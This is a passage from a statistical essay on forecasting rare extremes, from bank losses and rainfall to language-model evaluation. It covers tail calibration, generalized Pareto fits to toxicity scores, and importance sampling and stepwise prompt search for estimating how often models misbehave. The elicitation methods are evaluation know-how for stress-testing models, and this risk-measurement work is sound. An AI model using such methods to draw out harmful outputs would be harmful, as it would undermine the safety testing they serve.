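Banks face a similar problem with operational losses, such as those from fraud. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, assembled the largest early collection of loss records in 2002. It covered more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, grouped into eight business lines. Moscadelli (2004), in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, pooled the banks' data within each line and concluded that a threshold model from extreme value theory described the largest losses well.

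Pooling losses across banks makes the tail visible, since most banks have few very large losses of their own. But it also combines banks of different sizes with different controls, which alone can make a tail look heavy, so a heavy tail in the pooled data would not show that each bank's own tail is equally heavy.

In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan found weaker evidence against the log-normal when they studied individual banks. The losses appeared heavy-tailed, but a formal test could not rule out a log-normal. They had only one year of losses from each bank and described their results as preliminary. As with the tests of fit described earlier, failing to reject the log-normal does not make it safe to extrapolate from it.

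They then fitted a log-normal only to the losses above each of a series of high thresholds, and found that it also described the tail reasonably well. This is closer than the storm studies to the control that the language-model tests lacked. The result suggests that a log-normal can describe large losses adequately if it is fitted only to them. It doesn't establish which curve is right beyond the largest loss on record, and a bank's required capital depends on that region.

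### Attacks the size of 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest event in the record that Clauset and Woodard (2013) used in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They estimated the probability of at least one attack that large worldwide since 1968. They fitted several curves, including a power law and a log-normal, to the deadliest events in the record, and repeated the fits on resampled data to measure the uncertainty.

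The estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, which corresponds to 0.12 to 0.43 expected attacks. The highest expected number was less than four times the lowest, whereas the storm forecasts differed by a factor of more than 50. One likely reason is that all the curves described only the deadlier attacks, so the many attacks with few deaths could not make them diverge. Clauset and Woodard reached similar results with a history that stopped in 1998, so the estimates did not depend on including the event they were meant to explain.

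Even the lowest estimate does not make the attack extremely unlikely. Its occurrence is weak evidence about which curve is right, because an event that one model gives a 35% chance and another 11% favours the first model by only about three to one, and the record contains only one such event. The forecasts also assume that attacks continue at a similar rate and with a similar range of severity. This is harder to defend for terrorism than for storms or fires because attackers and governments respond to each other.

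### Daily rainfall

A single record rarely contains enough extremes to distinguish the log-normal from other distributions, but thousands of similar records might. *How extreme is extreme?* (Papalexiou, Koutsoyiannis and Makropoulos, 2013) uses 15,029 daily rainfall records from around the world, each 50 to 172 years long, and compares the highest values at each station with four tails. From heaviest to lightest, these were usually the Pareto, the log-normal, the Weibull and the gamma, which is a common choice for rainfall.

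Overall, the heavier-tailed distributions matched the observed extremes better than the lighter-tailed ones. The log-normal is one of the heavier candidates here, so a hydrologist who replaces a gamma with a log-normal will usually forecast more extreme rain. The log-normal may therefore be the cautious choice in a field accustomed to the gamma, although the complaint that it understates the tail makes sense in a field where the alternative is a power law.

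This comparison is stronger than any of the others because it uses so many stations. Chance can put an exceptional storm in one record, but it should not favour heavier tails across thousands of independent records. Neighbouring stations share storms, however, so there are effectively fewer than 15,029 independent records.

Together the stations have at least 750,000 years of observations, but these are not equivalent to a record of that length at one place, because each station has its own climate and the longest record covers only 172 years. The comparison therefore supports heavier tails for rainfall that recurs roughly once a century. An engineer designing a dam for the 10,000-year storm still has to extrapolate to about sixty times the length of the longest record.

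## Checking a tail forecast and choosing a method

Most forecasters have only one sample, and they must use it both to fit a curve and to check it. A few easy checks can reveal a curve that fails within the range of the sample, but no check can confirm the curve beyond the sample's highest score.

### Plot the tail

A forecaster should first plot log S against score, placing the i-th highest of m scores at S = i/(m + 1), and then draw the fitted curve over the points. The top 1% of 1,000 scores takes up a third of this graph's height but is barely visible on a histogram.

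If the curve understates the tail, the highest points lie to its right, and the gap widens towards the top. The running example with logistic scores shows this, again assuming that the ten highest scores have exactly the tail probabilities expected for their ranks. The fitted normal gives the tenth highest a frequency of one in 180 instead of one in 100, and the highest one in 14,000 instead of one in 1,000. If the curve overstates the tail, the highest points lie to its left. A sudden change of slope among the points suggests that a second population produces the highest scores.

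The highest point alone is weak evidence, since 1,000 normal scores have a 7% chance of including one that high. Counting the scores more than three fitted standard deviations above the mean is a better test. There will be four or more about 5% of the time if the scores are normal and about 62% of the time if they are logistic, so a sample with fewer than four could still have a logistic tail.

Fitting a straight line and a normal curve to only the ten highest scores, and adding both to the graph, shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. If the curves disagree at the forecast point, the sample isn't enough to tell which is right.

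### Forecast the scores left out

The forecaster can also test the method on a smaller version of the real forecast. With 1,000 scores, they can fit the curve to a random 100, forecast Q(900), compare the forecast with the highest of the other 900, and repeat this over many random splits.

The benchmark for the share of shortfalls is again 63%, not 50%. In the running example, a normal curve fitted to 100 scores falls short about 62% of the time if the scores are normal and about 94% if they are logistic.

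Those percentages are averages over many samples. Within one sample the splits are not independent tests, because the highest of all 1,000 scores lands among the 900 in nine splits out of ten. The forecaster therefore compares most of the forecasts with the same score, and if that score is unusually high, nearly every split can look like a failure. Comparing the forecast of Q(90) with the tenth highest of the 900 makes the result less dependent on a single score.

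The rehearsal also extrapolates less far than the real forecast, to nine times the size of the fitted sample instead of 100 times. Fitting to only ten scores would match the real ratio, but the fit would be mostly noise. A compromise is to repeat the test with left-out parts that are 3, 10 and 30 times the size of the fitted part. If the forecasts fall further short as the ratio rises, the real forecast will probably fall shorter still. Random splits can't reveal a kind of input that the whole sample lacks. Splitting by date or by source is a harder test, because the left-out part may then differ from the fitted part in the way that deployment differs from testing.

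Errors in quantiles and frequencies should be measured separately because, as Jones and colleagues found, moderate errors in quantiles can accompany extreme errors in frequencies. In the rehearsal with logistic scores, the forecast of Q(900) is too low by about 0.7 standard deviations, but the same fit understates the frequency at the true Q(900) by a factor of about 13. The forecaster should measure the frequency error at a threshold that several left-out scores exceed. With five such scores, chance makes the observed frequency uncertain by about 45%. With none, the ratio of observed to forecast frequency is zero, which doesn't show how large the error is.

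### Good calibration can hide a bad tail

A standard check for probability forecasts is to compute F(y) for each outcome y, which is the probability the forecast gave to values up to and including y. If the forecasts are right, the histogram of these probabilities is flat between 0 and 1, which forecasters call calibration.

The tail hardly affects such a histogram. With ten bars and 1,000 scores, each bar should contain 100. If the scores in the running example are logistic, the top bar contains about 89, which is close to the range that chance would produce. The small deficit suggests that the normal curve overstates the tail, although scores that should occur once in 100,000 cases occur 44 times as often as the curve predicts. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, illustrate the same problem with 1,000 outcomes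 whose histogram is flat, although a histogram of the 150 outcomes above a threshold is not.

Errors in different forecasts can also cancel. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, describe a forecaster who always blends the true curve with a copy shifted up or down at random. Every forecast is biased, but the histogram is flat. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) calls ordinary calibration "a fairly weak notion". Average accuracy scores don't solve the problem either. A proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but under any such rule, some forecast with the wrong tail comes arbitrarily close to that score. Allen and colleagues prove that combining several rules doesn't help.

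They propose checking the tail directly, in two parts. For a high threshold t, the occurrence ratio is

(number of outcomes above t) ÷ Σ(1 − Fᵢ(t)),

where the sum adds up the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understate how often outcomes exceed t. For each outcome above t, the forecaster then computes

vᵢ = (Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(t)) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)),

which is the outcome's position within the forecast's own tail. These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the outcomes exceed t by more than the forecasts implied. Forecasts are tail calibrated if, as t rises towards the highest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the v values approach an even spread. Both parts are necessary. A forecast that makes every high outcome ten times too rare still has evenly spread v values, because they depend only on the tail's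 shape above t.

For a single fixed curve such as the log-normal baseline, Allen and colleagues show that the definition is met exactly when the true S(t) divided by the forecast S(t) approaches 1. A fitted normal almost never meets this condition, because even if the scores are normal, a 1% error in the standard deviation eventually drives the ratio to zero or infinity. Shahroudi and Kull use a more practical standard, calibration at the threshold that matters for the decision. For the logistic scores, with t at the fitted Q(100), the occurrence ratio is 1.45. About 25% of the scores above t also exceed the fitted Q(1,000), when only 10% should.

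Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day precipitation forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Statistical post-processing made the forecasts much better calibrated overall, but their tails were too light above 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, and more so at higher thresholds. The post-processed forecasts were based on the logistic distribution, which has an exponential tail, so even an exponential tail was too light for heavy rain.

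Forecasts of record heat had the opposite error. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts for land areas worldwide in 2022. A conventional ensemble, a set of physics-based simulations, understated how often temperature records would be broken, with an occurrence ratio of 1.48. Converting the ensemble into an adjusted normal curve gave forecasts that looked well calibrated overall but overstated how often records would be broken, with a ratio of 0.72. Two AI weather models had ratios between 0.94 and 0.97.

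Counting misses alone would not have revealed this error. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every simulation in the raw ensemble, compared with 9–16% for the adjusted forecasts and 9–21% for the AI models. By that measure the adjusted forecasts did as well as the AI models, partly because they predicted too many records. A count of misses is therefore useful only alongside a measure that penalises forecasts that are too high.

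Shahroudi and Kull also use held-out data to correct the forecast. They adjust the forecast probability of crossing the threshold to match how often outcomes crossed it, then reshape the tail above the threshold to even out the v values. Across eight data sets, this improved calibration at the threshold, with some loss on other measures. The correction needs held-out outcomes above the threshold, so it can't help with a danger line that no score has reached.

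### Checking an extreme-value fit

A generalized Pareto fit needs its own checks because its forecast depends heavily on the shape ξ. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether ξ reveals differences between language models with similar average toxicity and similar averages over their worst tenth. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier scored every completion from 0 to 1.

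Zhou set the rules before these runs. Each fit had to have at least 500 excesses, pass the Anderson–Darling test of fit, and give a similar ξ at nearby thresholds. Two models counted as different only if their ξ values differed by more than 0.10 and their 95% intervals did not overlap. No pair of models met all the rules, and without the rules three false findings would have looked convincing.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, ξ appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97 when Zhou added random noise to one model's internal representation of the prompts. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot fits had passed the Anderson–Darling test, but each used only 100 excesses. The standard error of ξ from k excesses is about (1 + ξ)/√k, so the pilot's apparent increase of 0.28 was barely larger than its standard error of about 0.26.

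To detect a difference Δξ between two samples, each needs at least

k = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

excesses. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84. The table gives the results for ξ near zero.

| Difference in ξ | Excesses per sample | Observations per sample, if the top 5% are excesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

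These are minimums. In simulations with Zhou's stricter rules, a true difference of 0.10 passed at most about 46% of the time. The requirement also rises with ξ, to about 5,700 excesses for a difference of 0.10 if ξ is 0.9. A forecaster who needs only one estimate of ξ, accurate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, needs about 380 excesses when ξ is near zero, or nearly 8,000 observations if the top 5% are excesses.

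The scale of the scores also produced a false finding. Fits to the top 5% of the original scores gave ξ between 0.91 and 1.21, which would suggest extremely heavy tails. Scores that cannot exceed 1 do not have such tails, and three of the four fits failed the Anderson–Darling test. Zhou then applied the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which removes the limits at 0 and 1. For the top 1% of transformed scores, ξ was between −0.18 and zero, and all four fits passed the test.

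Zhou blames the ceiling at 1, because many very toxic completions score just below it. The change of scale probably matters too. Most toxicity scores were far below 1, where the logit of a score s is nearly log s, so an exponential tail on the logit scale looks like a power law on the original scale until scores approach the ceiling. Under either explanation, a forecaster should transform a bounded score before fitting its tail. The elicitation score ψ is already transformed.

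The choice of threshold produced the remaining false finding. Zhou compared the transformed scores at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. At the top 3%, two models differed by 0.139 in ξ and their intervals did not overlap. No pair showed such a difference at the other four thresholds, and one of the two models had an unstable ξ. A forecaster who had tried only the top 3% would have reported that difference as real.

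The study is stronger as a warning than as evidence that ξ carries no extra information. Only one pair of models was alike enough to compare in the final analysis, and they differed by 0.095, just under the limit of 0.10. Zhou also chose the top 1% for that analysis after seeing the results. A second score, the average improbability of the words in a completion, failed the test of fit at every threshold Zhou reports. Its highest values came from program code, website boilerplate and stray end markers, so its tail was probably a mixture.

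### A bound that assumes less

An extreme-value fit can understate the tail even when the data are log-normal. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, drew 200 values from a log-normal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. They estimated the probability of a value between 4 and 5, a range that contained none of the 200. The true probability is 2.14 in 1,000, but the upper end of the 95% interval from a GPD fitted to the values above 1.8 was 1.11 in 1,000.

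The GPD interval was often too low in repeated samples as well. Over 100 samples, its upper end reached the true value 62 times for the range from 4 to 5, and only 37 times for the range from 9 to 10. This may be partly because Lam and Mottet used an interval that was symmetric around the estimate. In the first example, its lower end was a negative probability. Roodman's asymmetric likelihood-ratio intervals for magnetic storms contained the true value far more reliably. In Lam and Mottet's example, a log-normal fitted to all 200 values would typically come within a factor of about 1.5 of the truth, but only because the data are log-normal.

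Lam and Mottet's alternative assumes only that the density is convex beyond some point a, meaning that it falls ever more gently. All the common curves satisfy this far enough out. The forecaster uses the data near a to estimate three numbers at that point: the tail probability β = S(a), the density η, and the rate ν at which the density falls. An optimisation then finds the largest probability that any convex tail consistent with those numbers could give the event. In the example, this worst-case bound was 8.8 in 1,000. Over the 100 samples, the bound was at least as high as the true probability between 94 and 100 times, depending on the range.

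The price is a bound that can be far too high. For values between 9 and 10, the true probability is 3.5 in a million, and the average bound was 2.3 in 1,000. For the chance of exceeding a distant threshold, the method is nearly useless. Lam and Mottet's formula implies a bound of at least

β − η²/(2ν),

however distant the threshold is. For an exponential tail this equals β/2, because a convex density can fall almost to zero and then spread the remaining half of the tail's probability thinly over enormous values. A developer who set a at Q(100) would therefore get a bound of at least one in 200 for every danger line, however high.

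The worst-case bound is better suited to ranges just beyond the data and to payments with an upper limit. For the Danish reinsurance contract that McNeil analysed, it capped the expected payment at 1.99 million kroner per loss, while the upper end of the GPD interval was 0.23 million. Lam and Mottet recommend the GPD for estimating an order of magnitude, and the worst-case bound when the limit must hold with high probability. Even the worst-case bound can fail if a separate population adds a hump to the tail, because it assumes that the tail density is convex.

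### Sampling the tail instead of extrapolating

Unlike storm researchers, who have to wait for more data, a developer can run the model again. Ordinary sampling needs many runs for rare events, because estimating a probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100 occurrences. For a one-in-10,000 event, that means about a million runs, though two techniques can reduce the number.

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate the elicitation probability p of a single query. They sample k answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and compute

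p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ)·P(xᵢ)/A(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if the answer xᵢ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and P and A are the probabilities of that answer under the original and altered models. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce an answer, that answer counts for one hundredth. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every bad answer that the original can.

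The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge the answers, and the second model's mistakes carry over into the estimate. Angell and colleagues checked the method against estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which are themselves imprecise for the rarest behaviours.

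Importance sampling could also allow tests of the log-normal baseline on whole sampled answers, because it can give a non-zero estimate for many queries that ordinary sampling leaves at zero. Forecasting across queries is still necessary, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change p by several orders of magnitude. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But the remaining group was only 2.3 times as large as the one used for the forecast, and a random split puts versions of the same request in both.

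Stepwise conditioning divides the distance to a rare event into shorter steps:

S(x) = P(X > x₁) · P(X > x₂ | X > x₁) · … · P(X > x | X > xⱼ).

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RARETRAP. It starts with up to 1,000 random prompts and keeps the top-scoring 10%, which sets a cutoff score. It then generates 900 related prompts that also score above the cutoff, and repeats the process with higher cutoffs. If about one in ten prompts passes each cutoff, four steps reach events as rare as one in 10,000. The method needs a graded score but no access to the model's internals.

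Eshra and colleagues measured how often answers exceeded a length limit or collapsed into repetition. Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 runs, and the lowest was about two in 10,000. Repeated estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in the four settings where the researchers compared the two, but the researchers did not validate the method for much rarer events. The prompts are artificial, and the rates depend heavily on which prompts are used. One model exceeded 20,000 tokens on 55% of prompts from one distribution and on 0.9% from another. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but not for forecasting how often users will see such answers.

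The intermediate steps also show the shape of the tail. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, one answer in ten exceeded 878 tokens, one in 100 exceeded 1,719, and one in 1,000 exceeded 8,118. A log-normal drawn through the first two points predicts a one-in-1,000 length of only 2,800 tokens and a frequency of about one in a million for answers longer than 8,118 tokens. A power law through the same points predicts 3,400 tokens at one in 1,000, which is also far too low. The longest answers may come from a separate population, and more sampling revealed how common they were when neither extrapolation would have.

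### Choosing a method

The table gives a starting point. Its limits are rough judgements from the evidence above, and the checks may overrule them.

| Situation | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New observations are cheap and the event is no rarer than about one in 10,000 | Count events, or sample the tail directly | The answer applies only to the inputs sampled |
| Strong independent reasons to expect a log-normal as far as Q(n) | Log-normal baseline with the Student t correction | Large errors if the reasons are wrong |
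| About 100 observations | Baseline and Gumbel-tail line side by side | The ten highest scores are partly bulk |
| About 1,000 observations, forecasting for up to 100,000 | Gumbel-tail line with Gringorten's plotting positions, plus a normal curve fitted to the same scores | Noise from using so few scores |
| About 8,000 observations or more | GPD with ξ estimated from the data | Sensitive to the threshold and the scale |
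| The forecast concerns a total or an average | A separate tail joined to the observed bulk | The joining point is partly arbitrary |
| A range just beyond the data, where an underestimate would be very costly | Worst-case convex bound | Far too high at long distances |

Before fitting, bounded scores need a logit or similar transform, and positive quantities that span several orders of magnitude usually need logarithms. Zeros and mixed populations need the treatments described earlier.

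How far a forecast extrapolates matters as much as the sample size. With ten scores, the estimated scale of an exponential tail has a standard error of about a third. If 1,000 observations are used to forecast the frequency of a one-in-100,000 event, the forecast is then typically wrong by a factor of about ten, and each further tenfold extrapolation roughly doubles that factor. For forecasts beyond 100 times the sample size, collecting more data is usually better than refining the curve.

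If an underestimate would do much more harm than an overestimate, the decision should rest on the upper end of the interval. In that case, the Gumbel-tail line is also safer than the baseline.

Whatever the method, the forecaster should report m and n, how the observations were sampled, the scale, the number of scores in the tail fit, an interval, and the results of the split test. For a GPD, Zhou recommends showing ξ with its interval across a range of thresholds. The report should also give a quantile and a frequency from each plausible curve. For the running example with logistic scores, these values would be as follows.

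| Curve | p exceeded by one query in 100,000 | Frequency of queries with p above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, fitted to all 1,000 scores | 0.09 | 1 in 120 billion |
| Normal, fitted to the ten highest | 0.32 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Gumbel-tail line | 0.43 | 1 in 200,000 |

Allowing one standard error either way for sampling widens the line's forecast of 0.43 to a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.64, which includes the second row's forecast but not the baseline's.
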